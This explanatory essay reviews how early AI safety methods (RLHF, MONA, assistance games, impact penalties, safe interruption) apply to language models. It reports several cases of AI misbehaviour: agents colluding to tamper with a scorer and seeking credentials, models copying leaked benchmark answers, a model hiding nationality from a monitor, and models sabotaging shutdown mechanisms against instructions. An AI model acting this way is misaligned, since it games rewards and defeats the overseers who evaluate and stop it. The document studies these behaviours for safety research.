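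The conclusion is plausible, but Gui did not train the models or examine how their developers had trained them. One DeepSeek model reasoned that people often build such benchmarks by copying a whole project and rewinding it to an earlier date, so the copy might still contain the solution. A model could have learned enough from ordinary text to make this sensible inference. Gui also chose tasks hard enough to provoke cheating, so the results do not show how common cheating is in everyday programming.

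Claude Opus 4.8 did not cheat in Gui's test, and Gui infers that Anthropic has fixed a problem reported in earlier Claude models. A study by Cursor, which Rogero cites, makes this doubtful. Cursor had another model review 731 attempts by Opus 4.8 at a public programming benchmark. The reviewing model classified 63 percent of the successful attempts as cases where Opus had retrieved a known solution instead of working it out.

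Both results may be right. Cursor's benchmark left solutions within reach, while Gui's did not, and a model that would not search for a hidden answer may still use one it comes across. Gui also counted routine browsing of a project's history as honest work, even if it revealed later changes. A model can therefore be recorded as cheating in one test but not in another. Gui did not test OpenAI's models because they were incompatible with the testing software.

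### A predicted danger or a learned shortcut?

Researchers who warned about reward gaming can fairly say they were right. Amodei and colleagues wrote in 2016 that an agent might interfere with whatever computes its reward, and ten years later hundreds of ExploitGym agents worked together to try. The agents understood that they were breaking the rules, and most of those that found the attack under way joined in, although Loosemore had argued that an intelligent system would see such tampering as foolish.

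More dramatic predictions have not come true. Karnofsky described a system that seizes its reward and then stops anyone from switching it off. The ExploitGym agents were trying to pass a test, and some ended their own runs to help others pass. But two-thirds of the sampled agents also showed interest in shared infrastructure or credentials, which they could use for many purposes. This resembles Omohundro's claim that systems with very different goals will tend to seek resources, although these agents mostly had the same goal.

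It is also unclear whether cheating becomes more common as models improve, and Rogero found conflicting evidence. In Cursor's study, more capable models generally cheated more, except for OpenAI's. The same was true on the ImpossibleBench benchmark, except for Anthropic's models, while the opposite was true on another benchmark, SpecBench. Cheating methods have become more sophisticated, but that would happen even if models cheated no more often than before.

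The alternative reading, that models learned shortcuts from leaky training environments, only partly explains what happened in July. It fits OpenAI's training records and explains why models search for answers where training environments have often left them. But an agent that had simply learned to submit leaked answers would have submitted its flag and passed. These agents held back because they believed the scorer would reject the flag, and then devised new plans to change the outcome. What they had learned was therefore general enough to apply to a scorer they had only imagined.

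The two readings are compatible, because the early warnings were about flawed rewards and a training environment that leaks answers is an example of one. Learning a shortcut is one way the predicted harm can occur. The readings differ more in what they imply about remedies. If models learn only particular shortcuts, sealing the leaks should remove most of the problem, but if they learn to pursue whatever a grader appears to reward, they will look for other ways to earn reward. Gui's sealed environment cannot show which is true, because the models had already been trained elsewhere. To find out, someone would have to train a model in sealed environments from the start and then test it in a leaky one.

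The incident does not settle Turner's prediction about reward optimisation either. Most of the agents on the message board had tasks they could not complete, so they never had to choose between getting reward and finishing the task.

These cases also lack a comparable model trained without RL. Models can exploit a flawed measure without RL. Rogero's example is a 2018 study by Zech and colleagues, who trained an image classifier on labelled chest scans to detect pneumonia. The classifier learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from, because some hospitals had more pneumonia patients, and it did much worse on unfamiliar scans. But a classifier cannot plan an attack on another company. A language model with the same pretraining as OpenAI's research model and no RL would be a closer comparison, but it might also lack the skill and persistence to carry out such an attack. If it did not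 cheat, researchers would still have to work out whether RL had changed the research model's inclinations or only its abilities.

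## What became of methods devised for reinforcement learning agents

Safety researchers of the mid-2010s devised methods as well as issuing warnings. If their work was misdirected, those methods should have become useless once AI stopped resembling the RL agents they were designed for. Research can outlast its original setting in several ways. Engineers may keep using a method. Researchers may look for new solutions to a problem that earlier work described, such as a learner that comes to avoid its off switch. A proof may still hold, but only for systems that meet its assumptions.

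### Learning a reward from comparisons

RLHF is the most widely used of these methods. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues wanted to train agents on tasks such as scrambling an egg, for which it is hard to write a reward function. They connected this difficulty to worries about AI pursuing the wrong goals, citing Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Having a person score everything an agent does would be impractical, because RL agents need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience.

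Their system ran three processes at once. The agent acted, and an RL algorithm adjusted its policy to earn more predicted reward. A person compared pairs of clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and a reward model learned to predict the choices. If r̂ is the reward it predicts for one step, and Σr̂ is the total over a clip, then

P(person prefers clip 1) = exp(Σr̂ for clip 1) / (exp(Σr̂ for clip 1) + exp(Σr̂ for clip 2))

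This is the Bradley–Terry model applied to clips. If the predicted totals are 3 for clip 1 and 1 for clip 2, the person should prefer clip 1 about 88 percent of the time. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10 percent of the time, which lowers the figure to 84 percent.

To test the method, they hid the true reward from the agent and used it only to measure results. On eight simulated robot tasks, 700 comparisons were enough to nearly match ordinary RL. Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 human comparisons each, were more mixed. The agent never got past the first level of Q*bert, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. In the driving game Enduro, it outperformed the same type of RL algorithm trained on the real score, because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking another car. The researchers also taught a simulated one-legged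 robot to do backflips, using 900 comparisons that took a person less than an hour.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" reported a failure of the reward model. When people's comparisons of the agent's behaviour were all collected at the start of training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies. The paper concluded that people need to keep giving feedback as the agent's behaviour changes.

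OpenAI researchers began applying the method, which had been tested on Atari games, to language models in 2019. People now compared written responses instead of clips, and training began with a pretrained model instead of an agent that knew nothing. InstructGPT and ChatGPT followed in 2022, and the method became a standard way of training language models, which learn mostly by predicting text. Developers such as Anthropic still train on preference data. Some systems, such as those trained with DPO, use the comparison formula without RL.

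### Credit and blame for RLHF

One objection is that others would have developed RLHF if safety researchers hadn't. Christiano and colleagues list ten earlier papers on RL from human ratings or rankings, and say their algorithm takes the same basic approach as two papers by Akrour and others from 2012 and 2014. They mainly claimed credit for scaling it up, from continuous tasks with four degrees of freedom to robots with dozens. Dragan recalls that one of her students at Berkeley was doing RLHF "before it was cool".

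A comment on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* makes a similar argument about ChatGPT. It credits ChatGPT to a team led by John Schulman, an RL specialist, and says he would have moved to language models after GPT-3 anyway and would probably have found RLHF or something equally good.

This evidence makes it likely that RLHF would have arrived eventually, but it doesn't show how much later. It also doesn't cleanly separate safety researchers from everyone else, since Schulman co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and Dragan had worked on alignment since 2015. The objection concerns who deserves credit for RLHF, so even if others would also have invented the method, that would not mean it was aimed at the wrong kind of machine.

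A more serious objection is that RLHF did more to speed up AI than to make it safe. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) defends his decision to work on RLHF from 2017 to 2020 and rejects several arguments that the work did more harm than good. He doesn't think all research on RLHF is beneficial, though. According to *Open problems and fundamental limitations of RLHF*, he described RLHF as a "basic solution" that would make it easier to work on harder problems, such as how to supervise AI on tasks people cannot judge.

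In comments on the post, critics pointed to ChatGPT's effect on investment. One thought it plausible that ChatGPT had led to $10 billion of investment. Another guessed that total investment in AI was between $200 billion and $500 billion, which would make ChatGPT responsible for 2 to 5 percent. RLHF was only one reason for ChatGPT's success, and a commenter argued that earlier chatbots had failed mostly because their underlying models were much weaker. But people preferred a small InstructGPT model to a much larger GPT-3, which suggests that the new training made models far more useful. InstructGPT also learned from written examples, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of RLHF.

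The safety benefits are just as hard to measure. Dragan describes a study in which RLHF made a model look better to human evaluators while its performance got worse. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) cites questionnaire-style tests by Perez and others in which models expressed a stronger preference for avoiding shutdown after more RLHF.

Nobody has convincingly weighed these effects against each other. But the two objections weaken each other, because if others would soon have invented RLHF, safety researchers can't have accelerated AI by much. The objection that they accelerated AI also contradicts Loosemore's, since research irrelevant to real AI could not have sped it up.

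### Limiting how far a model can exploit its reward model

The endless Pong rallies showed why a reward model needs safeguards. The most common is the KL penalty on drift, which Wang and colleagues include in the standard RLHF objective. *Learning to Stay Safe* (2026) puts a drift penalty to a new use, applying it when developers fine-tune a safe model on new data and making it stronger for riskier examples.

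However, a weak penalty doesn't reliably prevent gaming. In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on maths problems that contained a loophole, using a KL penalty of strength β = 0.001. Within about 50 training steps, the model's reward levelled off near 0.9. Its true score, measured on problems without the loophole, peaked at 0.505, fell to 0.19 after one pass through the data and reached 0 after two.

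Deng and colleagues say that strong penalties can prevent a model from learning much beyond what its reference copy can do. They instead train the model for a few steps on clean examples, find the main directions in which these steps change the weights, and restrict RL updates to those directions. With five directions, the true score was still 0.529 after two passes. This is a preliminary result for one small model, and they did not report the natural comparison, a run with a stronger KL penalty.

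Ensembles, groups of reward models trained on different samples of the data, have caught on less, and the standard RLHF objective still has a single reward model. Christiano and colleagues averaged the predictions of three reward models and asked people about the clips on which those predictions differed most. On some tasks, choosing clips this way made the results worse. An ensemble can reveal behaviour that its members score differently, but not a mistake that they all learned from the same people.

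### Approving each step

Some reward gaming takes several steps, each of which looks harmless. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a way to prevent it without having to detect it. Ordinary RL favours an action if it leads to high reward at any later point. MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, instead favours the action with the highest value of

immediate reward + approval

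where approval is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The overseer must judge whether the plan seems good and must not look at how it turned out. The agent can still learn long plans, but only ones whose individual steps make sense to the overseer.

Google DeepMind tested MONA in three settings. In one, a version of Gemini wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program that had to pass them. Under ordinary RL, it learned to write correct but very easy tests, so it earned high reward for poor programs. MONA used the same rewards but did not let the reward for the program influence how the model learned to write tests. The model earned less measured reward, but its programs did better on separate, high-quality tests.

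In another setting, a model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the summary alone. The researchers had built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer. Under ordinary RL, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of the summary. For example, it described a Welsh applicant more favourably than an English one with identical finances. A monitor looking for mentions of nationality almost never flagged a summary. The model trained with MONA did not learn to hide nationality in this way.

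The last setting, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid world in which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then score with both. Suppose that blocking it takes ten extra steps, each with a penalty of 0.01 points. Ordinary RL gives those steps credit for the extra point they make possible, a net gain of 0.9. MONA counts only each step's own penalty and the overseer's evaluation of it.

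In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) checked the original researchers' released data and added a version in which approval came from a trained classifier instead of a perfect overseer.

| Training | Blocked the camera to score twice | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RL | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with perfect approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with the best learned approval | 0% | 11.9% |

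The agent in the last row mostly failed at its task, which left it little chance to cheat, so its result doesn't show that learned approval is safe. The failure may be due to too little training, since Heath trained the agent for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work.

MONA depends heavily on how developers construct the approval. When Farquhar and colleagues based it on the decisions that a fixed copy of the model made from each summary, the hidden code for nationality returned. MONA also can't prevent gaming that takes a single step, such as writing the expected test answers into a program.

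Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later situations or rewards, though it may still have an incentive to mislead its overseer. The proof depends on what training optimises, not on the type of network, so it covers language models as well as agents on a grid. It doesn't cover goals a model acquired elsewhere, such as in pretraining.

Google DeepMind's researchers advised against training the systems of early 2025 with MONA and recommended improving monitoring first. MONA would probably have prevented AlphaGo from learning move 37 against Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to experts. Developers who used it would give up brilliant plans along with harmful ones. That seemed a poor trade while the harms were small, but it may look better after July 2026, when OpenAI's agents spent days on plans to get past a scorer.

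### Assistance games

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) treats helping someone as a two-player game, now usually called an assistance game. The person and the machine receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which depends on the situation s, the person's action a_H and the machine's action a_R. θ describes the goal, which only the person knows and the machine has to infer. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the main result is that a person who simply does the task as well as possible is not acting optimally in this game. It can be better to act in a way that teaches the machine.

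For years researchers could solve only tiny versions of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, because the machine has to plan while uncertain about its goal. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, exponentially reduced the computation required by using the fact that the person knows everything the machine doesn't. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, then studied the problem in the building game Minecraft, where an assistant helps someone build a house without seeing the plan. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses, while earlier studies had used fewer than 20 possible goals.

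PPO did badly. Early in training, most of the blocks the assistant placed were wrong and reduced its reward, so it learned to do almost nothing. AssistanceZero separates guessing the goal from acting on it. Its network predicts which block belongs in each place and what the person will do next, and a search like AlphaZero's uses these predictions to choose actions.

With a simulated person, AssistanceZero built about 26 percent of the house and reduced the person's building actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate a human expert reduced them only to 241. Real players rated AssistanceZero 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, the imitator 1.7 and a human expert 4.0. But the imitator learned from only nine recorded sessions with an expert, and Laidlaw and colleagues didn't test full RLHF, so the results don't show that assistance games would produce a better chatbot.

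Rewarding the assistant only for the blocks it placed helped PPO a little, but it could also give the assistant an incentive to stop the person from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

One proposal for language models is to have one model play a user with a hidden task while another judges whether the assistant completed it. The assistant would then have a reason to ask questions and less to gain from fooling the user. But the judge would still be a proxy, so the assistant could still find other ways to game the reward.

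According to *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025), nobody had yet applied assistance games to modern language model agents. The paper's method keeps a list of guesses about the user's goals, written in ordinary language, and this helped in three test domains. In theoretical work, *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) proposes algorithms for games of communication. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) identifies games in which a person can reveal the goal with one well-chosen action, such as picking between two moves that are equally good for the task.

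Assistance games remain a research topic and have not replaced RLHF. Part of the problem they were meant to solve has become easier, since language models already contain a good deal of information about what people want. The idea that a machine should stay uncertain about its goal and keep checking is still relevant, because a model that can predict what people usually want may still be wrong about what a particular user wants.

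### Penalties for side effects

Impact penalties are meant to prevent damage that designers forgot to mention. A robot that breaks the conveyor belt while making widgets has made it harder to achieve almost any goal in that factory. Attainable utility preservation (AUP), the method whose success puzzled Turner and led to his power-seeking theorems, measures this loss with a set of *n* extra goals. The agent's reward becomes

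R(s, a) − (λ/*n*) × Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, do nothing)|

where Q_i(s, a) is how well the agent could still achieve extra goal *i* after taking action *a*, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose breaking the belt lowers one such value from 5 to 1 and another from 8 to 6. The average change is 3, so with λ = 0.1 the agent loses 0.3 points.

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested AUP in SafeLife, a game in which an agent earns points for creating or removing some patterns of cells but can destroy others by accident. AUP needed only one randomly generated extra goal to reduce side effects. On the task with the most unpredictable environment, the AUP agent caused 39 percent of the side effects of ordinary RL and earned 11 percent more reward. On another task, it avoided only a quarter of the side effects. The agent stopped moving when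 the penalty was too strong.

*AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) argues that impact measures work only in fairly simple environments, such as grid worlds, because they require the agent to observe its whole situation. But Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapted AUP to language model agents. They replaced the extra goals with scores from a panel of reviewers. An action's penalty is the total difference between its scores and those of a cautious alternative. After each decision, the system raises λ if the outcome was bad and lowers it slightly if not. They prove that this keeps the long-run rate of bad outcomes at or below a chosen target if the cautious option is always harmless and the system finds out which outcomes were bad.

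In their main test, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 offered three solutions to each of 300 real programming tasks. The researchers had secretly told it to plant a security flaw in about half of its most thorough solutions. Ten copies of a weaker model reviewed the code. For the last column of the table, I calculated how many tasks a weighted coin toss between the cautious and the most thorough solution would solve with the same rate of flaws.

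| Rule | Solutions with planted flaws | Tasks solved | Tasks solved by coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always choose the cautious solution | 0% | 12.0% | 12.0% |
| Penalty, target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% | 13.5% |
| Penalty, target of 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% | 15.0% |
| Penalty, target of 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% | 18.5% |
| Always choose the most thorough solution | 55.0% | 29.0% | 29.0% |

The system hit its targets well, but the reviewers' scores added little. At the 5 percent target, using the scores gained about two tasks out of 300 over a coin toss. The method did better in a text adventure game, where it reduced ethical violations from 21.5 to 12.7 percent without lowering the agent's reward. Impact penalties have therefore found a use with language models, though so far only in experiments.

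### Safe interruption

Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, considered a person who sometimes presses a "big red button" to stop a learning agent from doing harm. If interruptions cost the agent reward, it may learn to avoid them, perhaps by disabling the button. Orseau and Armstrong wanted the agent to learn the same behaviour as it would have without interruptions.

They proved that a common RL algorithm called Q-learning already has this property and that a similar one, Sarsa, needs only a small change. Both estimate the value of an action from the reward *r* it brings and the value of what comes next:

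Q-learning: r + γ × (value of the best next action)

Sarsa: r + γ × (value of the next action actually taken)

Suppose a robot that enters a corridor can go on to earn at most 10, but staff interrupt half of its trips and send it home with nothing. If entering the corridor brings no immediate reward and later rewards are not discounted (γ = 1), Q-learning still values entering it at 10. Sarsa values it at about 5, so a robot using Sarsa would learn to prefer an uninterrupted detour worth 7.

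This proof has not transferred to language models. PPO and similar methods learn from the results of the actions the model actually took. If an interruption reduces reward, PPO makes the behaviour that led to the interruption less likely, much as unmodified Sarsa does. A language model also learns about shutdown from its training text, so it could resist even its first interruption.

The problem of agents resisting shutdown has carried over to language models. *The Law of Stop* (2026) cites experiments by Schlatter and others, with more than 100,000 trials on 13 models. Some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97 percent of runs to finish a task, even when the instructions explicitly told them to allow shutdown. This doesn't show a drive to survive, since the goal of finishing the task is enough to explain the sabotage.

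Researchers are still looking for new proofs. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes a way to modify a broad class of goals so that an agent pursuing them accepts interruption. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) ranks deferring to people and preserving their access to the off switch above an agent's task, and includes an extension of AUP among the agent's aims. These results apply to agents that have the specified goals, but developers still lack a dependable way to give a language model exactly the goals they choose.

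Current guidance for developers relies more on engineering. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes interruptibility a principle for AI agents and recommends shutdown mechanisms that work outside the agent's reasoning and that the agent can't tamper with. These mechanisms have to work even if the agent resists interruption, whereas Orseau and Armstrong wanted an agent that never learns to resist it.
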